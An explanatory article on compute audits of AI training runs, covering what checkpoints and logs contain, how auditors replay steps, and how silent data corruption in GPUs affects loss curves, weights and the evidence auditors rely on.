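# Training logs and checkpoints as evidence in compute audits

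## What is a compute audit, and what records does it rely on?

A compute audit is an outside check of how much computation a developer used to train an AI model, and often of what that computation was for. For example, an auditor might check a developer's claim that it trained a model with less than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Some laws set thresholds in FLOP, so a developer may have good reason to stay below a threshold, or to make it look as if it did.

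An auditor has to work out a model's total training compute from evidence, because no meter in a data centre shows it. Most of that evidence comes from the trainer, which ran the training and kept the records. Papers on the subject often call the auditor the verifier and the trainer the prover. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a monitoring scheme for AI chips in which the verifier might be a government overseeing its own companies, or one state checking another. He assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. Total training compute comes first on his list of things a verifier could find out by monitoring.

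Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) had already called for audit trails, meaning traceable logs of the steps in building and operating a system, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They also complained that developers had no standard way to measure compute, because low-precision arithmetic, mixed hardware and the reuse of trained models made reported figures hard to compare. They suggested that better figures might let an auditor notice that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncover undeclared work. Comparing an organisation's available compute with the compute accounted for by its declared work is now known as compute accounting. It widens the audit a good deal, because the records of every large job on the chips become relevant, including jobs unrelated to the model in question.

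### One training step, and how chips share it

Training a model means repeating one procedure, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, the software draws a batch of examples, which for a language model are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token, and the software combines its errors into one number, the loss. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how a slight change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would change the loss. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

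Most large language models use an optimizer called Adam or a close relative of it. For each weight *w* Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. With common settings, and leaving out some small corrections, an update with gradient *g* and learning rate *η* goes:

- m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
- v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
- w ← w − η · m / √v

These averages are the main part of the optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights and optimizer state stay fixed through the forward and backward passes and change only in the update. A run therefore has a definite state between steps, which a trainer can save and an auditor can later try to reproduce.

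A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide each training step among many. Data parallelism gives different groups of chips different parts of the batch and then combines their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips, and pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of the model to different chips. Meta combined all three for its 405-billion-parameter model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one configuration in which 16,384 GPUs used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). The GPUs formed 128 groups of 128, and each group processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for a total of about 16.8 million tokens.

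The state of the run is spread across the memory of thousands of chips, so saving it means collecting every piece at the same step. How the work is divided among chips also affects the arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which chips add up their gradients changes the last digits of the sum. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains this effect in its account of a one-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. An auditor who repeats a step on a different number of chips may therefore get a slightly different result from the trainer's, even if the trainer was honest.

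### What a checkpoint has to hold

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at one step. Trainers save checkpoints mainly to recover from crashes. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe the contents in the system that ByteDance uses, and other training software saves much the same things:

- The weights.
- The optimizer state, which for Adam means *m* and *v* for every weight, usually alongside a higher-precision copy of the weights themselves.
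- The position of the learning-rate scheduler. Meta's schedule for the 405-billion-parameter model climbed to a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ over 8,000 steps and then declined towards 8 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredfold range.
- The state of the random-number generators, on which any later random choice in the run depends.
- The data position. This can be more than a counter. For OPEN-1B it comprises the number of documents consumed from each source, how many times the run has been through each source, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and the half-filled window of text left over at the moment of saving.

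The weights are the smaller part of a training checkpoint. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Maurya and colleagues found 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer state, spread over 156 files. Developers who publish a model normally release only the weights.

Saved weights are enough to use a model but not to resume its training exactly. For example, late in a run, Adam's running averages for one weight might be 0 for the gradient (*m*) and 1 for the squared gradient (*v*). If the next gradient is 1, *m* becomes 0.1, *v* stays at 1, and the weight moves by 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. If someone instead restarts from the saved weights alone, both averages start at zero. Adam rescales them to correct for this, so the same gradient makes both equal 1 and the weight moves by η, ten times as far. The two runs therefore diverge at the first step, even though the data and the gradient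 are identical.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, defines each training step as a transition (S_{i−1}, x_i) → S_i, where S_i is the complete state after step *i* and x_i is the batch. An auditor can *replay* a step by restoring the earlier state and feeding in the batch, then compare the result with the later state. If the saved state lacks the optimizer averages or the data position, the auditor's result will differ from even an honest trainer's, so the comparison can't show whether the trainer was honest.

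Shavit uses the term "training transcript" for the checkpoints, code, settings and ordered data that the trainer says produced the model. His example of what the trainer should save during training is intermediate weights, but an exact replay requires the fuller training state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that, with an entire transcript and a data centre that both sides trust, partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, including the architecture, settings and data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds more basic items that a trainer should tie to the finished model, including library versions, chip type, driver versions, start and end times, and a checksum of the training logs. If the driver version is missing, a replay may fail without anyone being able to tell why.

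### The logs, and who writes them

Checkpoints show the state at intervals. The logs cover what happened in between and around them.

| Log | Who or what writes it | Audit questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training metrics: loss, gradient size, learning rate at each step | The trainer's own training code | How many steps did the run take? Did the loss behave as it does in real training? Where did the run jump back or restart? |
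| Data order | The data loader, also the trainer's code | Which examples did the model process, in what order, and how many tokens in all? |
| Job scheduler | The cluster's scheduling software, under the trainer or a cloud provider | Which jobs held which chips, and from when to when? |
| Hardware events | Drivers and monitoring software, with causes often added by engineers | Why did the run stop or slow down? Which chip failed? |
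| GPU-hours | The data centre's accounting or billing system, usually working from scheduler data | How much chip time did the project use, and how much went elsewhere? |

An auditor has to estimate the total FLOP count, because none of these records gives it directly. The estimate can start from the metrics and data logs, which show how much training took place, or from the scheduler and GPU-hour records, which show how much machine time it used.

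The metrics log is the record outsiders see most often. *Position* (2026), a paper on checking published machine-learning research, proposes that conference reviewers compare experiment logs with the claims in submitted papers. It argues that this check ensures the reported numbers are backed by real training traces, but does not fully prevent manipulation of the dataset. Compute auditors have the same difficulty. A smooth loss curve over 500,000 steps is decent evidence that someone trained a model for that many steps, but much weaker evidence about the model's size or its training data.

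Logs from different sources also disagree for innocent reasons. Donaghy and colleagues used six machines with eight GPUs each for 29.5 days, of which 27.8 went to pretraining and the rest to failures and engineering problems. They therefore had the machines for roughly 34,000 GPU-hours and used 32,000 of them for training. An auditor with only those two totals would need the failure records to explain the difference of about 2,000 GPU-hours. Such records grow long on larger clusters. Meta logged 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its 405-billion-parameter model, more than eight a day, of which 419 were unexpected. It attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A hardware-event log thus mixes machine-recorded events with engineers' conclusions, such as the suspected problems here.

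A company that trains on its own cluster controls every writer listed in the table's middle column, which is a concern for auditors. If it rents from a cloud provider, the provider keeps the scheduler and billing records, which helps if the provider is independent. Some researchers want the chips themselves to keep a record. Shavit proposes firmware that would, at random moments, save a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An auditor could then add up the receipts back to the random weights at the start. Both are proposals, and trainers would first have to adopt the hardware and firmware.

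### Four properties of a record

People tend to ask whether a log is "reliable", which runs together four different things.

A record is complete if it holds every entry it is supposed to hold. Some records are incomplete by design. The tool that Meta used to trace communication between GPUs, for example, writes to a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries overwrite the oldest. Engineers can use it to diagnose a hang that happened the same morning, but not to reconstruct the previous month's communication.

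A training log is accurate if each entry records the correct value of the quantity it names. A bug that divides the loss by the wrong number of examples makes the log inaccurate, even if the run itself was sound.

A record is unaltered if it has not changed since it was written. Records are sometimes altered for legitimate reasons. Wan and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance used to run scripts that downloaded a checkpoint, regrouped it for a different number of chips and uploaded new files. This procedure changes every file but should preserve the training state the files encode.

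The last property is that the record matches the run it is said to describe. Suppose a trainer logs a small run and submits the log as the record of a much larger one. The log is complete, accurate and unaltered, but it comes from training a different model.

Cryptography can help a lot with the third property but much less with the fourth, as an experiment by Xia and colleagues illustrates. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and sealed the records cryptographically, so that any later edit would show. Before training, they arranged for some of the entries to be false. The sealed record for step 35 gave the size of the weight update as zero, but when a separate program restored a checkpoint and repeated the computation, it got about 0.085. The seal was still intact because no one had edited the false entry after the software wrote it.

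Conversely, an accurate checkpoint can mislead an auditor. A faulty chip can return a wrong value without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption, and that value can pass into the weights. The next checkpoint then stores the damaged weights. It is a complete, accurate and unaltered record, because those were the weights at that step, but a replay on a healthy chip will still disagree with it. To the auditor, the mismatch may look much like the result of a trainer tampering with the model.

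### Honest error and falsification

An honest error is a fault in the run or its records that the trainer did not intend. Falsification is making, changing or withholding a record to mislead. The two differ in what the trainer knew and meant, which no file contains, so auditors often have to use the same evidence to investigate both. *Goku* (2025), a paper on a family of video-generation models, similarly mentions in passing that reloading a checkpoint can help investigate "unintentional errors or malicious attacks".

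The kind of false report an auditor should expect depends on what the reporting party gains from it. A provider that a client pays for fine-tuning profits by doing less work than it reports, for instance by skipping updates. Xia and colleagues designed their system to catch that kind of cheating. A trainer under a 10^25 ceiling instead gains by reporting less than it did, for instance by leaving out a training stage or a second cluster. Replay is poorly suited to catching this because an auditor can replay only what the trainer hands over, and every step of an understated record may pass. Xia and colleagues state that passing their audit does not establish how much compute the provider used. Completeness is the hardest of the four properties to establish for a claim of "less than", and the auditor needs scheduler and hardware records for the chips the declared run did not use as well as for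 those it did.

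## What is silent data corruption, and how often does it occur in training runs?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when hardware produces a wrong value without signaling an error. It can make an honest record fail a replay, so an auditor needs a rough idea of how many such errors an honest run contains. Published figures from Meta and ByteDance imply roughly 0.3 to 0.7 detected cases per million GPU-hours. At those rates, a run of 50 million GPU-hours would have about 14 to 33 detected cases, plus an unknown number of undetected ones.

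### How a chip gets a calculation wrong

A GPU does arithmetic by passing electrical signals through chains of transistors. At each tick of its clock, the chip stores whatever signal has reached the end of the chain. If a signal arrives late or too weak, the chip may store a 0 where it should have stored a 1. Most arithmetic circuits produce only one answer and have nothing to compare it with, so the chip doesn't detect the mistake.

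Manufacturers leave a safety margin, running the clock a little slower and the voltage a little higher than most chips need. Several things can use that margin up, or defeat it:

- Manufacturing defects. A slightly malformed wire or transistor can slow down one path through the chip, and factory tests may never use that path under demanding conditions. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of GPU faults in training, notes that heavy training workloads can activate hidden defects that factory stress tests would probably miss.
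- Ageing. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. According to the vendor's analysis, repeated heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors. Only 25% of the confirmed cases came to light in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year after it.
- Voltage, clock speed and temperature. Lower voltage slows transistors down, and a faster clock gives signals less time to arrive. A marginal chip may work when it is cool and lightly loaded, then fail in the middle of a large job.
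- Radiation. A stray particle, for example from cosmic rays, can flip a bit in a perfectly healthy chip.

Radiation is the best-known of these causes but probably not the main one today. In a 2025 account of faults in its data centres, Meta wrote that engineers had cut radiation-type bit flips to about one fault per million devices, whereas SDC now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices. Meta did not state a time period, so these figures show which problem is bigger but not how often a given chip fails. Radiation could matter more if companies put data centres in space, a possibility that *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) raises.

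### Why error-correcting memory does not help

Data-centre GPUs have error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores a few check bits beside each piece of data. When the chip reads the data back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A mismatch shows that a bit changed in storage. Common versions can repair one flipped bit and detect two.

ECC therefore protects a value between writing and reading, but it can't detect a value that was already wrong when it was written. Suppose a faulty multiplier computes 3 × 4 and returns 13. The memory stores 13 with valid check bits and later returns it without reporting an error. A chip could check its arithmetic by doing every calculation twice, but that would roughly halve its speed.

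In field data, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent data corruption. Clock speeds, temperatures and status registers also looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. So an auditor can't treat a clean hardware-event log as evidence that the arithmetic was correct.

Silent corruption can also occur in memory. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a second ByteDance study, in which one bit of a stored value flipped between the forward and backward pass and ECC did not detect it. They found no cases of corruption in communication between chips, and suggest that this is because network links have several layers of error checking while arithmetic units have few.

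Faulty arithmetic also tends to change more than one bit of a result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports the results of simulating faults in a GPU's logic gates for more than three million simulator hours. When a fault flipped bits in the result, it usually flipped several. Other faults replaced the result with zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). The proportions may differ for real faults in data centres.

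### One-off faults and defective chips

A transient fault happens once, on healthy hardware, and repeating the calculation gives the right answer. A defect stays in one device and can corrupt its results repeatedly. Engineers call such defects permanent, which can mislead because the chip may still give the right answer nearly every time.

Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already produced silent data corruption, and only one run differed from the rest. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication. In one calculation the correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the chip occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they rescaled the inputs, the errors occurred only in certain numerical ranges.

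Zheng and colleagues measured how often each defective GPU failed when they replayed the workload that had exposed it. Some failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Four of the GPUs made errors in matrix multiplication, but not in the two 16-bit formats tested. Language-model training does much of its matrix arithmetic in 16-bit formats, and all four GPUs would have passed a test limited to those two.

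*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Harvard and Amazon, found a similar spread among 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of SDC. The researchers paired each one with a healthy machine doing the same training. In one experiment, three of the 15 made no errors. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong. Some of the 15 had passed their initial checks and started failing only after use in training.

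Every SDC incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, after gaps ranging from seconds to days. This suggests that a small number of bad chips cause most of the SDC that operators detect in training. One GPU with a memory fault passed all offline tests straight after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Such intermittent faults make disputes harder to settle, because a trainer can repeat a suspect step on the chip that corrupted it and get the right answer.

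### What companies have reported

Large operators first documented the problem in ordinary processors. Meta says it began identifying frequent problems in its fleet in 2016, and it published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* in 2021. In one of Meta's cases, a single wrong computation caused a data-processing application to lose rows from its output. Google engineers published their own report the same year. Ma and colleagues cite both reports for the finding that defects in particular devices cause SDC, and that these defects show up only at certain temperatures or levels of use.

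Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), its first report on the Gemini models, that SDC events could be expected to affect training "every week or two". Some later papers, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, present this expectation as something Google observed. The report doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run, so the figure can't be converted to a rate per chip-hour.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes six (1.4%) of the 419 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day period of training to silent data corruption (SDC), compared with 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory and 54 to software bugs. With 16,384 GPUs running throughout, the period comes to 16,384 × 54 × 24 ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours, which gives a rate of about 0.28 SDC interruptions per million GPU-hours.

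The count of six is uncertain because Meta's report lists SDC among "suspected" hardware problems, and SDC may also have caused some interruptions listed under other headings. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Tremodeux, Benoit and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of SDCs in the same 54 days between 6 and 104. The slide with this range doesn't show how it was derived, but 104 would mean nearly five SDCs per million GPU-hours.

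A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger count but uses a looser definition. It lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs and classifies 37 of them (5.5%) as "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption", which also covers NaN errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, in investigations that took several hours to several days.

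The newest field data come from the two ByteDance studies, both published in July 2026. They count different things:

- Lei and colleagues checked calculations while training was in progress, over 35 million GPU-hours. They report 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Twelve incidents came from comparing two executions of the same calculation, which should match exactly. The other six came from checksums and statistical warnings. They counted a warning only if they later confirmed that the GPU was faulty, and then only the last warning for that GPU.
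- Zheng and colleagues diagnosed jobs after something had visibly gone wrong. Their abstract reports 40 incidents, but elsewhere they describe the 40 as defective GPUs. An incident here therefore seems to mean one chip that they confirmed as faulty, however many errors it had made. Without a total of GPU-hours, this figure does not convert to a rate either.

Adding the two totals could count some GPUs twice, because Zheng and colleagues used their system alongside other SDC detection tools at the same company.

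### The figures on a common scale

| Source | What counts as one event | Events | GPU-hours | Events per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | An interruption that Meta attributed to SDC | 6 | 21.2 million | 0.28 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | An interruption due to SDC or other numerical errors | 37 | About 57 million (inferred) | 0.65 |
| Lei and colleagues | An SDC incident, as defined above | 18 | 35 million | 0.51 |
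| Lei and colleagues | A faulty GPU | 13 | 35 million | 0.37 |
| Lei and colleagues | An incident that visibly disrupted training | 3 | 35 million | 0.09 |

The SDC rate for Salpekar and colleagues is an estimate, because they do not give the length of the job. They report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which is about 12 per million GPU-hours if each server has eight GPUs. SDC's 5.5% share of those interruptions is about 0.65 per million GPU-hours. They also report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If SDC made up the same share of those failures, its rate would be about 1.8 per million GPU-hours.

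The differences between the rows mean little. The Llama 3 figure is based on only six events, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6 per million GPU-hours. The comparison also depends on what is counted. Salpekar and colleagues report more events per GPU-hour than Lei and colleagues, but their seven bad machines come to only 0.12 per million GPU-hours, a third of the rate at which Lei and colleagues found bad GPUs.

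The scale of a run matters much more. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a small model, so that outsiders could check the training. The run used 32,000 GPU-hours, so at 0.5 per million GPU-hours, the expected number of detected SDCs is 0.016. An auditor should therefore expect the log of a run that size to show no SDCs. If a trainer reported none in a run of 50 million GPU-hours, it most likely didn't check for them thoroughly.

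### Every rate counts only what someone detected

The observed rate of SDC is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. If a company catches half of its SDC events, the true rate is double the published one. Nobody knows what fraction companies actually catch, because undetected errors aren't recorded.

Only three of Lei and colleagues' 18 incidents visibly disrupted training. A company running the same jobs on the same GPUs without their monitoring might have reported 0.09 events per million GPU-hours instead of 0.51. Meta's six incidents are all interruptions, so they exclude any error that changed the weights without stopping the job. Zheng and colleagues report that even when a job fails, engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before anyone considers the hardware.

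The monitoring also missed some calculations, because it checked only a sample of some of them to save time and did not cover every part of the model. Lei and colleagues later found one more faulty GPU in a part it did not cover. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but they left it out of the total because no offline test could reproduce the fault. They also periodically repeated whole training tasks, and the losses matched each time. This is some evidence that they had not missed many defective chips, though they say they can't rule out undetected cases.

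Detecting faulty chips also changes the incident rate, because the trainer can then remove them. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. A low count late in a run may therefore mean that the trainer has already found its worst chips. If the trainer had no monitoring, a low count is very weak evidence about its hardware.

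## What does a corrupted calculation leave in the loss log and the weights?

A corrupted calculation often leaves a lasting change in the weights but no visible trace in the loss log. When researchers trained the same model on faulty and healthy machines, the loss curves were almost identical while the weights moved steadily apart. Larger errors can stop the run or make the loss jump. The effect depends mostly on the error's size and where in the training step it occurs.

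### What one wrong bit does to a number

Much of the arithmetic in language-model training uses bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven give the fraction (the number's finer digits). For example, 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its fraction bits are all zero. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 126, or 01111110 in binary.

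| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The last result is about half the largest number that bfloat16 can hold. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how faults spread through language models, gives the general rule. If the exponent bits are numbered from j = 0 (lowest) to j = 7 (highest), changing bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The rule fails when the format can't represent the result. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity and 2.0 into zero.

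Gradients are usually much smaller than 1, so more of their higher exponent bits are 0. A flip in one of those bits therefore tends to make a gradient too large, which does more damage than making it too small.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, researchers at Technische Universität Berlin flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, testing one bit position at a time, while training a model with 60 million parameters. Only the five highest exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss, and the top three produced NaN values. Real faults often change several bits at once, so these single flips are a simplification.

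### From one wrong value to the next checkpoint

If a chip gets one number wrong in the forward pass, the error can spread to everything later layers compute from that number. Some operations shrink the error, such as normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size.

A corrupted calculation changes the loss if it affects the model's predictions, but the log usually records an average over the whole batch. In the Llama 3 configuration with 128 groups of GPUs, a batch has 2,048 sequences. If an error raised the loss on one sequence from 2 to 4, the logged loss would rise by 2/2,048, or about 0.001. That would usually be too small to notice among the normal fluctuations between steps.

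The backward pass reuses values from the forward pass, so a forward error also distorts the gradient. An error can also occur in the backward pass alone. The software has already computed that step's loss by then, so the logged value is correct, and any effect on the loss can appear only at a later step.

Next, the groups of chips average their gradients. With 128 groups, averaging divides one group's error by 128, which helps against small errors but hardly at all against an error of 10³⁸. All the groups then apply the same wrong update, so their copies of the weights still match, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

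Most runs also use gradient clipping. The software calculates the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. If the norm exceeds a limit, often 1, the software scales every gradient down by the same factor. One enormous wrong gradient can therefore make up nearly all of the clipped norm, leaving the correct gradients close to zero.

The Berlin study describes a more extreme case, in which the norm overflows to infinity, which makes the scaling factor, and so all the gradients, zero. The optimizer then moves the weights using only its running average of earlier gradients. The chips have still done a full step of computation, so the step counts towards the run's total FLOP even though the model learned nothing from the batch.

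The optimizer can also remember a bad gradient for a long time. Take a weight for which Adam's running averages are m = 0 for the gradient and v = 1 for its square. Suppose a fault produces a gradient of 1,000, and clipping doesn't reduce it:

- m becomes 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.
- v becomes 0.999 + 0.001 × 1,000², or about 1,001.
- The weight moves by η × 100/√1,001, or about 3.2η, where η is the learning rate. A gradient of 1 would have moved it by 0.1η.

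Even if every later gradient is correct, m shrinks by only 10% per step, so it keeps moving the weight in the wrong direction. The weight moves about 30η in total, mostly within 20 steps. The other average, v, takes much longer to recover, needing roughly 7,000 steps to get close to normal. After 1,000 steps it is still about 370, which makes normal updates to that weight about 19 times too small. Many language-model runs use 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.999 and 0.001 in the formula for v. The same bad gradient then raises v much higher, to about 50,000, but v gets equally close to normal in roughly 210 steps.

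Without clipping, a large enough gradient can make v infinite. The weight then never changes again, because every later update is zero. In the Berlin study, this happened to enough weights to stall training entirely.

The next checkpoint saves the damaged weights along with the damaged averages. If the chips work properly from then on, they compute each later step correctly, but from a wrong state. Suppose a trainer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and a fault occurs at step 1,400. A replay from step 1,000 to 2,000 on healthy chips won't match the record, but a replay from step 2,000 to 3,000 can match exactly. The mismatch is confined to one interval, even though the fault affects the weights for the rest of the run.

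### Training on machines known to be faulty

To measure the effects of real faults, Ma and colleagues used their 15 pairs of unhealthy and healthy machines, with a compiler that fixed the order of operations. The researchers confirmed that healthy machines always produced identical results, so they could attribute any difference within a pair to SDC. They then looked at three levels:

- **Parts of the model.** After each attention or feed-forward calculation, the researchers compared the two machines' results and overwrote the unhealthy machine's values with the healthy ones. (Attention lets each token draw on other tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately.) On ten of the twelve machines that made errors, fewer than 2 values in 10,000 were wrong. The wrong values could be wildly wrong, though. At the worst moment on one machine, they were off by an average of more than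 100 times the correct value.
- **One optimizer step.** Here the researchers let errors build up within a step, compared the gradients, and then reset the weights to the healthy machine's. The norm of the gradient error was never more than 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient. On 12 of the 15 machines it stayed below 2%.
- **A period of training.** The researchers then trained a model the size of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps without correcting anything. The loss on every unhealthy machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted further and further apart.

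One machine produced exactly the right weights until about step 450, after which its weights quickly diverged from the correct ones. On most of the machines, the weights drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error changes the weights slightly and that training itself then widens the difference. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how many errors occurred.

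The same team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, on six question-answering tasks. Most of the differences between models from the unhealthy and healthy machines were no larger than ordinary variation between runs. On one task, OpenBookQA, models from the unhealthy machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model on up to 17% of the questions, but changing the order of the training data on a healthy machine produced 19% disagreement.

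The one severe failure was on another task, CosmosQA. The loss on one machine jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in the run and recovered.

Later experiments on 12 defective machines suggest that SDC does more harm when training is already unstable. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst final loss was only 0.17% above the healthy machine's. At ten times that rate, five machines had clearly worse results, and training on one machine diverged, meaning that the loss climbed and did not recover. When training at this higher rate started from a healthy checkpoint saved after the first 2,000 steps, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above normal.

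Whether a faulty machine produces errors can also depend on model size. One of the 12 machines made no errors with the standard model but produced NaN values with a model whose layers were more than twice as wide. Larger models may load the chips more heavily, or use faulty circuits that smaller models leave idle. A trainer or auditor who tests suspect hardware with a small model could therefore miss a fault that affected the real run.

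### Faults that fade and faults that last

Real faults appear at unpredictable times, so other researchers inject artificial ones. The Berlin study did this on a single GPU with models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Forward-pass faults mostly caused brief jumps in the loss or no visible change. Backward-pass faults did more harm because they corrupted the gradient directly. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but some backward faults pushed it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. In the tests that compared different parts of the calculation, every run with an injected fault ended with different weights from the fault-free run, even when its final loss was normal.

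The frequency of faults made a large difference. The smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps without faults. When the researchers injected one type of fault at different rates, the results were:

| Fault frequency | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 step in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 step in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 4.30 |

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected a fault about once every 100 steps, choosing the types that did the most damage. The final loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50 for the smallest model and 3.34 instead of 3.26 for the largest. Fault-free runs reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps sooner, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. An auditor who estimated compute from the final loss alone might conclude that such a run had taken only 6,000 or 7,000 steps, when the chips had performed 10,000.

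*TrainSDC* compared faults in different parts of two models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters. Their effects differed most clearly within attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to calculate how heavily each token should weight the others, then mixes the values in those proportions.

Forward faults in the values and the feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss, but these mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys caused much smaller jumps but left some of the largest differences in loss at the end of training. The researchers attribute this to the conversion of attention scores into proportions, which limits the size of the error without correcting it. The model still attends to the wrong tokens, and the resulting gradient carries that error into the weights. An auditor who looked only for large jumps in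 the loss would tend to miss some of the forward faults with the most lasting effects.

Faults in the backward pass were harmful in most parts of the model. *TrainSDC* also tested a larger Llama model, with about a billion parameters, by injecting faults in both passes. Corrupting ten numbers at a time raised its final loss by 0.017 and changed its weights by 0.69%, while corrupting 100,000 at a time made training diverge.

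*LLM-PRISM* simulated a different problem, a single GPU with a permanent defect among 16. Its researchers completed 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models and found four kinds of damage:

| Outcome | What the loss log looks like | NaN values? |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Isolated jumps, then a return to normal | Yes |
| Spike and degrade | Frequent jumps and a rising loss | Yes |
| Silent degradation | A smooth curve that settles too high | No |
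| Gradual drift | A normal curve throughout | No |

Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the number format, ended with a prediction error within 1% of normal, which is about how much healthy runs vary. But models with gradual drift still scored somewhat lower on separate language tests, so a normal prediction error did not rule out damage. Faults that began early in training tended to do more damage than later ones, which fits the finding that faults are more harmful when training is less stable.

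The studies disagree about which calculations are most sensitive. *LLM-PRISM* found that errors in the weight gradients did less harm than errors in forward outputs, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted the gradient errors. The Berlin study found the backward pass much more sensitive than the forward pass, but it used one GPU and a different kind of fault. An auditor therefore can't dismiss an error as harmless just because of which calculation it occurred in.

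### The loss curve as evidence

A normal loss curve is good evidence that a model was learning, but it doesn't show that the chips computed every step correctly. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run, by 1% in one test and by 10% in another. The loss initially differed from the unmodified run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

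On a GPU with a real defect, the same team found errors in the intermediate values well before any difference in the loss. A jump in the loss may therefore come long after the first wrong step, and the trainer may have saved several damaged checkpoints in between.

Bad data, software bugs and an excessive learning rate can all make the loss jump, so a jump does not prove that a chip was faulty. Zheng and colleagues describe a case at ByteDance in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. At least six had loss spikes, while others ran normally. The spikes came at different steps, whereas a software bug would usually cause them at the same step each time. This pattern, which the log of a single run could not have shown, led the engineers to suspect the hardware, and they eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

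Small differences in loss are even harder to interpret. In another of the team's tests, moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

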